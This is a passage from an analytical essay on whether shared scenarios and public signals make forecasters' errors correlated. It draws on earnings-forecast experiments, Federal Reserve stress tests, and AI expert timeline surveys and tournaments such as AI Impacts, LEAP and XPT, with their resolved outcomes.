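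Seeing other forecasts made individual forecasters more accurate but made their average forecast less accurate. That can happen only if their errors become more alike, and the spread of forecasts was 11% narrower when forecasters could see others' forecasts than when they could not. The public-signal model predicts this pattern unless the signal is very precise.

The evidence is weaker than the number of wins makes it look. If each comparison were a coin toss, 62 or more wins out of 103 would come up about once in 40 tries, whereas Da and Huang put the odds of the 62 wins being luck at less than one in 10,000. In the smaller comparison, the blind average was closer by a total of 3.2 cents a share in its ten wins and further off by the same total in its two losses. Nearly all of the shortfall in those losses came from the drug company Gilead. Blind users had underestimated its earnings by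 53 cents on average, and seeing other forecasts moved them 3 cents in the right direction.

Because of these results, Estimize began hiding other forecasts from all users until they had entered their own. Before the experiment, the site's average forecast was more accurate than the average of Wall Street analysts 57% of the time. In the year after the change, this rose to 64% for the same companies. Other things may have changed between the two periods, so this is less convincing than a randomised comparison. For announcements with more than 30 forecasts, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance.

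Da and Huang also identified the users whose forecasts others viewed most. These users were no more accurate than anyone else, but when they forecast above the current average, the final average tended to rise. If they were optimistic while the company's share price was falling, the final average became less accurate because later forecasters copied the mistake instead of cancelling it out. Becker found that groups followed a central person in much the same way, but he had chosen that person at random. Estimize users chose whom to look at and still did not pick better forecasters, which is a reason to be careful about treating an AI forecaster's large audience as evidence of accuracy.

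Blind users could still see the company's past earnings and the average forecast from Wall Street. So the experiment removed one of their several shared sources, much as skipping a scenario exercise would for an AI forecaster. Unlike a scenario, though, the Estimize page showed only numbers, without arguments.

Earnings forecasters also learn the actual results every three months, so Estimize could try a new design and find out within a year whether it worked. An organisation that collects forecasts about 2035 can't find out that quickly. Its participants may also have less private information to protect, in which case hiding other people's forecasts would help less.

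### Central bank forecasts

A central bank that publishes its inflation forecast gives every private forecaster the same public signal, which should narrow the spread of their forecasts. We can't infer from the Estimize result whether their average forecast would become less accurate, because central banks are unusually well informed, as Svensson pointed out.

Even if private forecasts become more accurate, the cause may be unclear. Some central banks began publishing forecasts as part of adopting inflation targets. A successful target makes inflation steadier and therefore easier to predict, so private forecasters might have become more accurate even without reading the bank's forecast.

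A central bank can also help make its forecast come true, for example by raising interest rates if inflation looks likely to exceed the forecast. Private forecasters who copy the bank are therefore relying partly on its ability to control the outcome. The writers of an AI scenario have no comparable control over AI progress, so even clear evidence that central bank forecasts improve private ones would be weak evidence about the effect of scenarios.

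### Bank stress tests

Every year the Federal Reserve imagines a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each large American bank would lose. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. Like the British government's AI scenarios, the imagined recession is meant to test plans and is not a forecast.

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on its scenarios before using them. Michael Barr, who had previously led its supervision of banks, cast the only vote against. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that banks would concentrate on passing the published test and spend less on assessing risks for themselves. This could create a "model monoculture", with banks relying on the Federal Reserve's models and a limited range of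 scenarios. Any risk that the models missed would be a shared blind spot. The worry about consensus scenarios in AI is very similar.

Barr was also concerned that banks would all buy the assets whose losses the models underestimate. Suppose a published model predicts that one type of loan would lose 4% of its value in a recession, while banks' own analysts expect 8%. A bank with $100 billion of these loans would need $4 billion of capital to cover the predicted losses, though its analysts expect to lose $8 billion. Every bank would have a reason to hold more of these loans, and a recession would leave all the banks short of capital at once. The test leaves out the further losses that banks in trouble would cause one another.

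No one in this example believes the model. The banks' private forecasts could be accurate, or wrong in unrelated ways, and the banks would still fail together because the rules reward them all for the same behaviour. Institutions can therefore fail together even when their forecasting errors are uncorrelated. Similarly, if a government judged AI companies by how well they had prepared for one published scenario, the companies might all prepare for it even if their own forecasters expected something else.

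### The case for publishing the models

In a statement supporting the proposal, the Federal Reserve (2025) argues that openness would increase confidence in the test's fairness and let the public help improve the models and scenarios. Banking and business groups had sued over the secrecy in December 2024. In a joint statement included in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they argue that the old procedure broke administrative law and denied banks due process.

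Even when the Federal Reserve kept its models secret, every large bank's capital requirement depended on them, so a mistake in the models could leave all the banks with too little capital. Publishing the models makes such a mistake easier for banks to exploit, but also easier for outsiders to find. AI scenario writers who publish their assumptions and calculations make a similar trade-off.

Barr expected banks to object to assumptions that raised their capital requirements and say nothing about those that were too generous, so each round of comments would push the models toward lower requirements. He calculated that three of the proposed model changes would have made projected capital about $115 billion higher in a recent test. The Federal Reserve estimated that all the changes together would have little effect on requirements. Barr doubted that this would last, because the change that was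 supposed to offset the others relied on banks' own estimates of their income and expenses.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. Barr again voted against them. According to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the final rules are much the same as the proposal. The public can comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. This makes the banks somewhat less dependent on a single scenario, although the same institution writes both shocks.

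From 2028, each bank's capital requirement will be based on the average of its last two stress test results. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to cut year-to-year swings in these requirements by about half. Averaging alone would achieve this if the results varied randomly from year to year, because the newest result would count for only half of the average. The requirements will be steadier whether or not the test scenarios resemble the next recession.

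Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the think tank Better Markets, would go further than Barr. He wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less by arranging their business to suit the scenario. Most AI scenario exercises already work this way, since their results don't determine how much capital anyone must hold.

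It is too early to know whether a model monoculture will develop, because the rules are only two months old. Researchers could look for one by checking whether banks' holdings and internal loss estimates become more alike. Checking the accuracy of those estimates would be much harder. Banks see ordinary loan losses every quarter, but severe recessions are rare, so a shared mistake about them could go unnoticed for years. In this respect, stress tests resemble long-range AI forecasts more closely than earnings forecasts do.

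## The spread of opinion in AI expert surveys

If forecasters have been taking their dates from the same few scenarios, their survey answers should have become more alike. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about timelines since 2012, well before most of today's scenario exercises began, so recent answers can be compared with earlier ones. This comparison could show whether opinion has narrowed, though the surveys can't yet show errors on milestones that are decades away. However, researchers have usually published a central date and much less about the range around it.

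### Central dates since 2012

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025), Müller and Bostrom report surveying 170 people in 2012 and 2013, including conference attendees and some of the most cited AI authors. They asked when there would be an even chance, and when a 90% chance, of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was around 2040 to 2050 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

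AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began its surveys in 2016. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom had used the same term for a machine that could carry out most human professions, so the later dates forecast in AI Impacts' surveys don't mean that experts had become more pessimistic about AI progress.

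The central date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the October 2023 survey, fourteen months later, it was 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. Its *FAQ*, from October 2025, describes the results as "coming soon", but none seem to have appeared. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey of AI researchers. More than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which is a view about policy rather than dates.

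On Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time, the central date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Dates in the AI Impacts surveys also moved earlier, but those surveys used a different definition and a different group of respondents.

### How far apart the answers are

The 2047 figure is the year in which the researchers' average probability reached 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how AI Impacts calculated it. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year.

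An average like this doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. The average is 50% if ten people all give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and also if five are certain it will have arrived by then and five are certain it won't. Adamczewski looked at individual forecasts for the automation of all occupations and found something close to the second case. For 2080 and 2100, many people gave probabilities near zero and many others gave probabilities near 100%.

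He also published the raw answers for 2023. Among the researchers asked to name the year by which HLMI had an even chance of arriving, the median answer was 20 years away. About 15% said 7 years or less, and about 15% said 50 years or more. The middle 70% of answers ran from 2030 to 2073.

| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | Central date for a 50% chance | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
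| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Machines can do most professions | 2040–2050 | No interquartile range |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 | A sample of individual curves |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 | A sample of individual curves |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 | Middle 70%: 2030–2073 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | All occupations can be automated | 2116 | Middle 70%: 2043–2223 |

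Adamczewski combined the questions on tasks and occupations to work out what chance each respondent gave to full automation by 2048. The middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. This spread suggests that the field had not settled on one view of the future, but the survey took place eighteen months before *AI 2027* came out.

Finding out whether researchers had converged would require calculating the same range for each survey round. This should be feasible because almost all the questions are identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). But when forecast dates move closer to the present, we should expect the range in years to narrow even among people who never speak to one another. Suppose that impressive news leads every respondent to halve the time they expect HLMI to take. Answers of 7, 20 and 50 years become 3.5,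 10 and 25 years, and the range shrinks from 43 years to 21.5, but the longest forecast is still about seven times the shortest. Comparing the ratios between forecasts would be a fairer test of convergence.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts surveys mostly different people each time. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow the same people for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three monthly surveys, or waves.

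Those waves included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Each wave has five or six questions and took the median expert 44 minutes. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued written reasons. For many quantities, they give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates.

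The panel overlaps with the groups that write scenarios. Most of the policy researchers work for a few organisations, including RAND, Epoch AI and the Centre for International Governance Innovation. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited, but the results barely changed when Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight.

LEAP also gives its panellists shared evidence. Each question comes with background information and, where possible, a historical figure to start from. For the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, this figure was 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied about 4.1%. Everyone on the panel had seen the lower figure, and anyone who anchored on it would have forecast too little use of AI. Once the institute publishes forecasts, panellists can also compare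 their own with other people's, so later answers are not fully independent of earlier ones.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

Murphy and colleagues split the variation in the panel's forecasts into two parts. They treat each expert's answers as a range of possible outcomes with its own centre and width, and pool all the ranges. The variance of the pooled forecasts is then:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

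In a hypothetical example, three experts expect AI to assist with 10%, 20% and 30% of work hours, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 8², or 64. Their central forecasts differ from the mean by −10, 0 and 10, so the variance between them is 200 divided by 3, or about 67. The total variance is about 131, of which 51% comes from disagreement between the experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty.

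Across all the LEAP questions that let people express both, disagreement also accounted for 51% of the variance and uncertainty for 49%. On the real question about work hours in 2030, the median forecast was 18%. The interquartile range of the experts' central forecasts was 9% to 30%, and the typical expert's own middle range was almost as wide, from 9% to 28%. Disagreement's share of the variance was larger at longer horizons, rising from about 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030.

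This split is useful because a scenario could affect the two parts in opposite ways. Suppose the three invented experts attend an exercise and all come to expect 20%. If they are as uncertain as before, the total variance falls by about half. But the exercise might also give them several new futures to consider, making each of them less certain. If each expert's standard deviation rises from 8 points to 11.4, the total hardly changes. A chart of the pooled forecasts would then look much the same as before the exercise, even though the experts no longer disagreed.

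Neither part measures error correlation. The split also depends on assumptions about the shape of each person's forecast, because three figures don't determine a whole curve. It would be useful if the institute asked the same people the same questions each year. A fall in disagreement while individual uncertainty stayed constant would be a much better sign of convergence than a change in the median.

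### LEAP's first and eighth waves

The Forecasting Research Institute has repeated at least one question. In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 on the scale is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average level respondents expected in each wave. The averages for experts and superforecasters cover the 264 who answered both times.

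| Group | First wave | Eighth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the groups fell by half. By the eighth wave, the two groups' probabilities were almost the same. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8 and 24% to Level 9, while superforecasters gave 34% and 23%. The largest difference was at Level 10, a change on the scale of the rise of humans, to which experts gave 11% and superforecasters 8.5%.

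These figures are averages across each group, so we can't conclude from them that everybody now agrees. A group in which everyone gives Level 8 a 35% chance has the same average as one in which half give it 70% and half give it 0%. The institute did not publish an interquartile range for either wave, so it isn't clear whether the spread within each group fell.

The share of experts whose single most likely level was Level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, which is a hint that their answers had moved closer together. Among superforecasters, the most popular level changed from 7 to 8, but its share rose only from 38% to 43%. These shares don't measure how far the other answers were from the most popular level. If the remaining experts had moved from Levels 7 and 9 to Levels 5 and 10, the spread could have grown even as the most popular level gained support.

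Individual changes also went both ways. About three-quarters of participants ended within one level of their first forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. A scenario that pulled everybody in the same direction would not produce so many large downward changes, though it might if people who started very high were moving towards the middle. The institute could settle this by publishing each participant's first and second answers together, without names.

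Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had. People who discover they were further from the truth ought to revise more, and this alone could make the two groups' forecasts converge.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts called that period "eventful", and even researchers who had never read a scenario had good reason to bring their dates forward. News could also have affected LEAP's eighth wave, on a smaller scale. On 8 May 2026, three days before the wave closed, METR published a much higher estimate of what AI systems could do, so panellists who answered late could have seen it when the others had not.

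A single estimate can move a whole group's forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Project's forecasters reacted in November 2026 to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a leading company's human researchers before 2029. After METR's estimate, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it is near the bottom of that range, they may all have moved their forecasts too far.

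These forecasters also write scenarios together, so nobody can say how much of their agreement comes from METR and how much from years of shared work.

Survey results can change when different people respond, even if no one changes their mind. In 2023 AI Impacts began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, and about 15% of the 20,000 or so people it contacted took part. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely to respond than average, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner. LEAP lost 23% of its experts between the first and second waves. The institute compared only people who had completed both waves, which avoided counting departures as changes of opinion, but it could not know how the people who left would have answered.

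The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and asked others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though they ought to be similar because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. The 69-year gap is more than five times the widely noticed change in the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

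Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the difference between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People had to think about several particular jobs before answering the question about occupations, and this may have reminded them of difficulties. Some may also have considered the physical work in an occupation, or the time employers would take to adopt the machines, though the question was only about whether machines could be built.

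Even with the definition fixed, the answers depended on the form of the question. When researchers named the year by which HLMI would have an even chance of existing, the median answer was 20 years away. When AI Impacts supplied the years and asked for probabilities, the median answer was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

A change in a survey's wording could also narrow the spread. If "AGI" means a good chatbot to one expert and a machine that can run a factory to another, their dates will differ even if they expect the same things to happen. A precise definition removes that difference, so forecasters would appear to have converged because they were now answering the same question.

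In the AI Impacts surveys, opinion appears to have moved sharply in one direction while remaining very divided. In LEAP, two groups moved closer together on at least one question. Neither result shows that scenarios caused the change. LEAP's panellists have written more than a million words explaining their forecasts, and a researcher could search these explanations for scenarios and authors that many panellists cite. Shared citations would show what panellists were reading, but would not prove that it influenced their forecasts.

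### Questions that the panel itself will settle

The central dates for AGI in LEAP's eighth wave were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute had asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and for the year this would happen if it did. Both groups gave a median probability of 80%. The dates are therefore predictions of when most panellists would agree that AGI existed, and they don't account for the chance that this doesn't happen before 2100.

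LEAP's first wave used a similar method for the general pace of AI progress. The institute wrote slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each one best matched reality. On average, experts expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match.

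Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is expected to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% chance of winning the election. Similarly, one panellist might be sure that 60% of her colleagues will choose the rapid scenario. Another might think there is a 60% chance that rapid progress will be so obvious that everyone chooses it, and a 40% chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 60%, but only the first is certain that the rapid scenario will win the vote.

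Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, at first defended the use of probabilities. In December 2025, after further criticism from Bouchard and the blogger titotal, the institute corrected the wording. The institute now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The number was correct, but readers who treated it as a probability would all have made the same mistake.

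Murphy's reason for the method was that the institute wants to pay people for accuracy, but no official statistic measures the general level of AI progress. A vote by a large panel may be the best substitute. He also pointed out that most LEAP questions have ordinary answers, such as a benchmark score or an electricity use figure.

However, people who want to win a prize on such a question have to predict their colleagues' opinions, as in the beauty contest that Morris and Shin modelled. A panellist might think that most of the others have read *AI 2027* and will interpret events in 2030 in its terms. She would then have a better chance of winning if she forecast what a believer in *AI 2027* would say, even if she thought the scenario was wrong.

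The method could also conceal a shared blind spot. If panellists expect rapid progress because they trust benchmarks too much, and in 2030 they vote that progress has been rapid for the same reason, their forecasts will match the vote almost perfectly. The mistake affects both the forecasts and the outcome, so it never shows up as an error. A researcher looking for correlated errors should leave out questions settled by the panellists' own vote, or at least score them separately.

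Bouchard's first complaint was that the slowest of the three scenarios might lead everyone to expect more progress, because even in that one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Murphy replied that the slow scenario would still be the best match if progress were slower than that, and that some panellists thought the world had already reached it. Both of Murphy's points are fair, but they don't rule out an effect on the answers, and wording effects can be enormous. According to Bouchard, an earlier survey by the institute got a median of 5% for the risk of human extinction by 2100 when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. Without a second version of the scenario question, nobody can tell how much the three options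 affected the answers.

### Economists with the same scenarios

The institute gave much the same three scenarios to a different group in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy. Respondents first made forecasts based on everything they believed, then made others assuming each scenario had come true. The survey took about eight hours on average, longer than many scenario exercises.

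In the general forecasts, every group's median for annual economic growth in the five years to 2030 was nearly the same, at 2.4% or 2.5%. People disagreed more when they had to assume rapid AI progress. The middle 80% of the economists' pooled growth forecasts ran from 0.7% to 4.6% in the general case and from 1.2% to 6.4% in the rapid scenario. For the late 2040s, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% after rapid progress, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%.

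People given the same account of AI's abilities evidently still disagree about its consequences. Karger and colleagues estimated that most of the economists' long-run disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how soon such AI would exist. Opinions differed more within each group than between groups.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap*, a survey note from Anthropic, that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the staff and the public seem to differ mainly about AI's abilities. This contrasts with Karger and colleagues' finding, but the two are compatible because Karger and colleagues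 were explaining why experts differ from one another, while Sacher and colleagues compared an AI company with the general public. Employees of one company hear much the same things about AI, so they may agree about its abilities without a shared scenario exercise.

The economists' survey doesn't test how scenarios affect forecasts, because everyone read all three and there was no comparison group without scenarios. The participants also only had to suppose that a scenario was true. Someone can spend eight hours working out the consequences of rapid progress and still think it unlikely, as most economists did. On average, they gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance of being the one a panel of experts would pick.

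Disagreement about a scenario's consequences also doesn't guarantee that people's errors will differ. In a hypothetical case, one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 7% if it happens. Another gives it a 50% chance and expects 3%. Both expect 2% otherwise, so they both forecast 2.5% overall (0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2 and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2). If rapid progress arrives and growth turns out to be 5%, both overall forecasts are too low by 2.5 percentage points, and averaging them doesn't help. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario, however, miss by 2 points in opposite directions, so averaging those gives the correct 5%.

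## AI forecasts checked against outcomes

Opinion surveys show how much forecasters disagree, but not who is wrong. AI forecasts from several groups can now be checked because their dates have passed. These groups include people who debated for four months, followers of an AI newsletter and LEAP's panel. The results provide initial evidence on whether forecasters with different views make the same mistakes.

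### Four months of debate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some were experts on one of these threats, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interview the institute's research director, who describes four stages:

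1. Each person forecast alone.
2. Experts joined teams of experts, and superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters worked together, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and revised a last time.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views, even though participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts and could win money for persuading others. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five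 years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

The XPT result is evidence against the idea that people who read and discuss the same material will end up with the same forecast. It may not apply to scenario exercises, because the XPT put two opposing camps on the same teams, while most exercises give everybody one account of the future and don't ask anyone to argue against it.

Participants also had less contact with each other than five million words suggests. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another participant had wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

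But a lack of engagement can't fully explain the disagreement. The institute later brought together 22 people with more extreme views on AI, one group putting the risk of disaster at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely came to understand one another's arguments, yet their estimates converged very little. The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer, but even the best one they found would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

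Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the XPT paid people partly for predicting what other participants would say. Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the people best at this gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. This would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who predict opinions well also predict events well. But superforecasters did better on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The score may therefore partly measure how well someone knows the prevailing view.

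### How the first XPT forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
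| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both groups stopped forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so it is hard to attribute their shared error to a single social circle.

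Both groups gave the Olympiad result a notably low probability, and the size of their errors is more informative than their direction. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% has a negative error, so the two groups could not have missed in opposite directions.

The two questions on climate technology are better for comparing the direction of errors, because participants forecast quantities and could have been too high or too low. Superforecasters and experts were too optimistic on both. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively.

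Experts expected more progress in AI and climate technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation of participants' scores. If everyone had made identical errors, the median would have been no more accurate than any one forecast, so participants' errors still differed considerably after four months of discussion. Some of the gain probably came from the fact that a few extreme answers barely affect a median, which helps even if most participants share a mistake. The median was no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

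The outcomes did not help settle the argument about AI risk, because participants who were more accurate on the short-range questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-range danger. This may be because the two camps had expected similar things in the near term. The experts' central date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, and the interview with Karger describes "remarkable agreement" on other questions about AI progress. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed roughly eightfold, yet the same benchmark scores surprised both groups three years later, so wide disagreement about a distant outcome doesn't prevent shared errors about the next few years.

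### Forecasts from people who expected rapid progress

The XPT's participants may have known too little about AI, but another survey tested people who followed it closely. AI Digest, which explains AI developments to a general audience, recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and X posts, to forecast AI progress through the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI analysed the results in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and describes the questions as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview".

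| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software fixes | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
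| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good. On average, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance.

The revenue forecast was much worse. It was too low, even though these respondents were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone else. Some of them also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the RE-Bench ranges contained it, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did.

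Part of the revenue error came from shared evidence. The survey gave all respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' combined annual revenue, based on an August 2024 number for OpenAI. By the end of 2024 the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, faster than respondents expected.

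The errors on Cybench look more like a shared blind spot. Of the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, many argued that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. Published scores rose much further than respondents expected. Something similar may have happened with biological and chemical weapons. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for these from medium to high, but it did. Some respondents again expected OpenAI to play down the danger, but Epoch AI thinks the main mistake was underestimating how much AI could help people without expert training.

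The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath may have been partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. The announcement evidently caused this shift, and the errors of people who answered before and after it partly cancelled. If everyone had answered afterwards, the forecast would have been less accurate, even though they would have had better information.

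### LEAP's early results

Some of LEAP's shorter-range forecasts are already out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the panel's fourth survey, which closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early.

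According to a comment under the institute's post, the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the best four models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The experts' forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two problems. That was clearly too low, but a miss of three problems on one small test is not much evidence about how well they forecast AI in general. The panellists also disagreed a good deal, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

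In the eighth survey, panellists forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, as measured by METR. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

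This question stays open until the end of December, but the May result had already passed the public's median forecast and was only 18 minutes below the experts'. The groups' forecasts for 2026 were also close together, although their longer-range views differed widely. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same reliability by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. As in the XPT, an early result could surprise all three groups even though their longer-range forecasts were up to nine years apart.

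### Why a few surprises are not enough

AI forecasters may well make correlated errors, but these results, even taken together, are too short a run of surprises to establish that.

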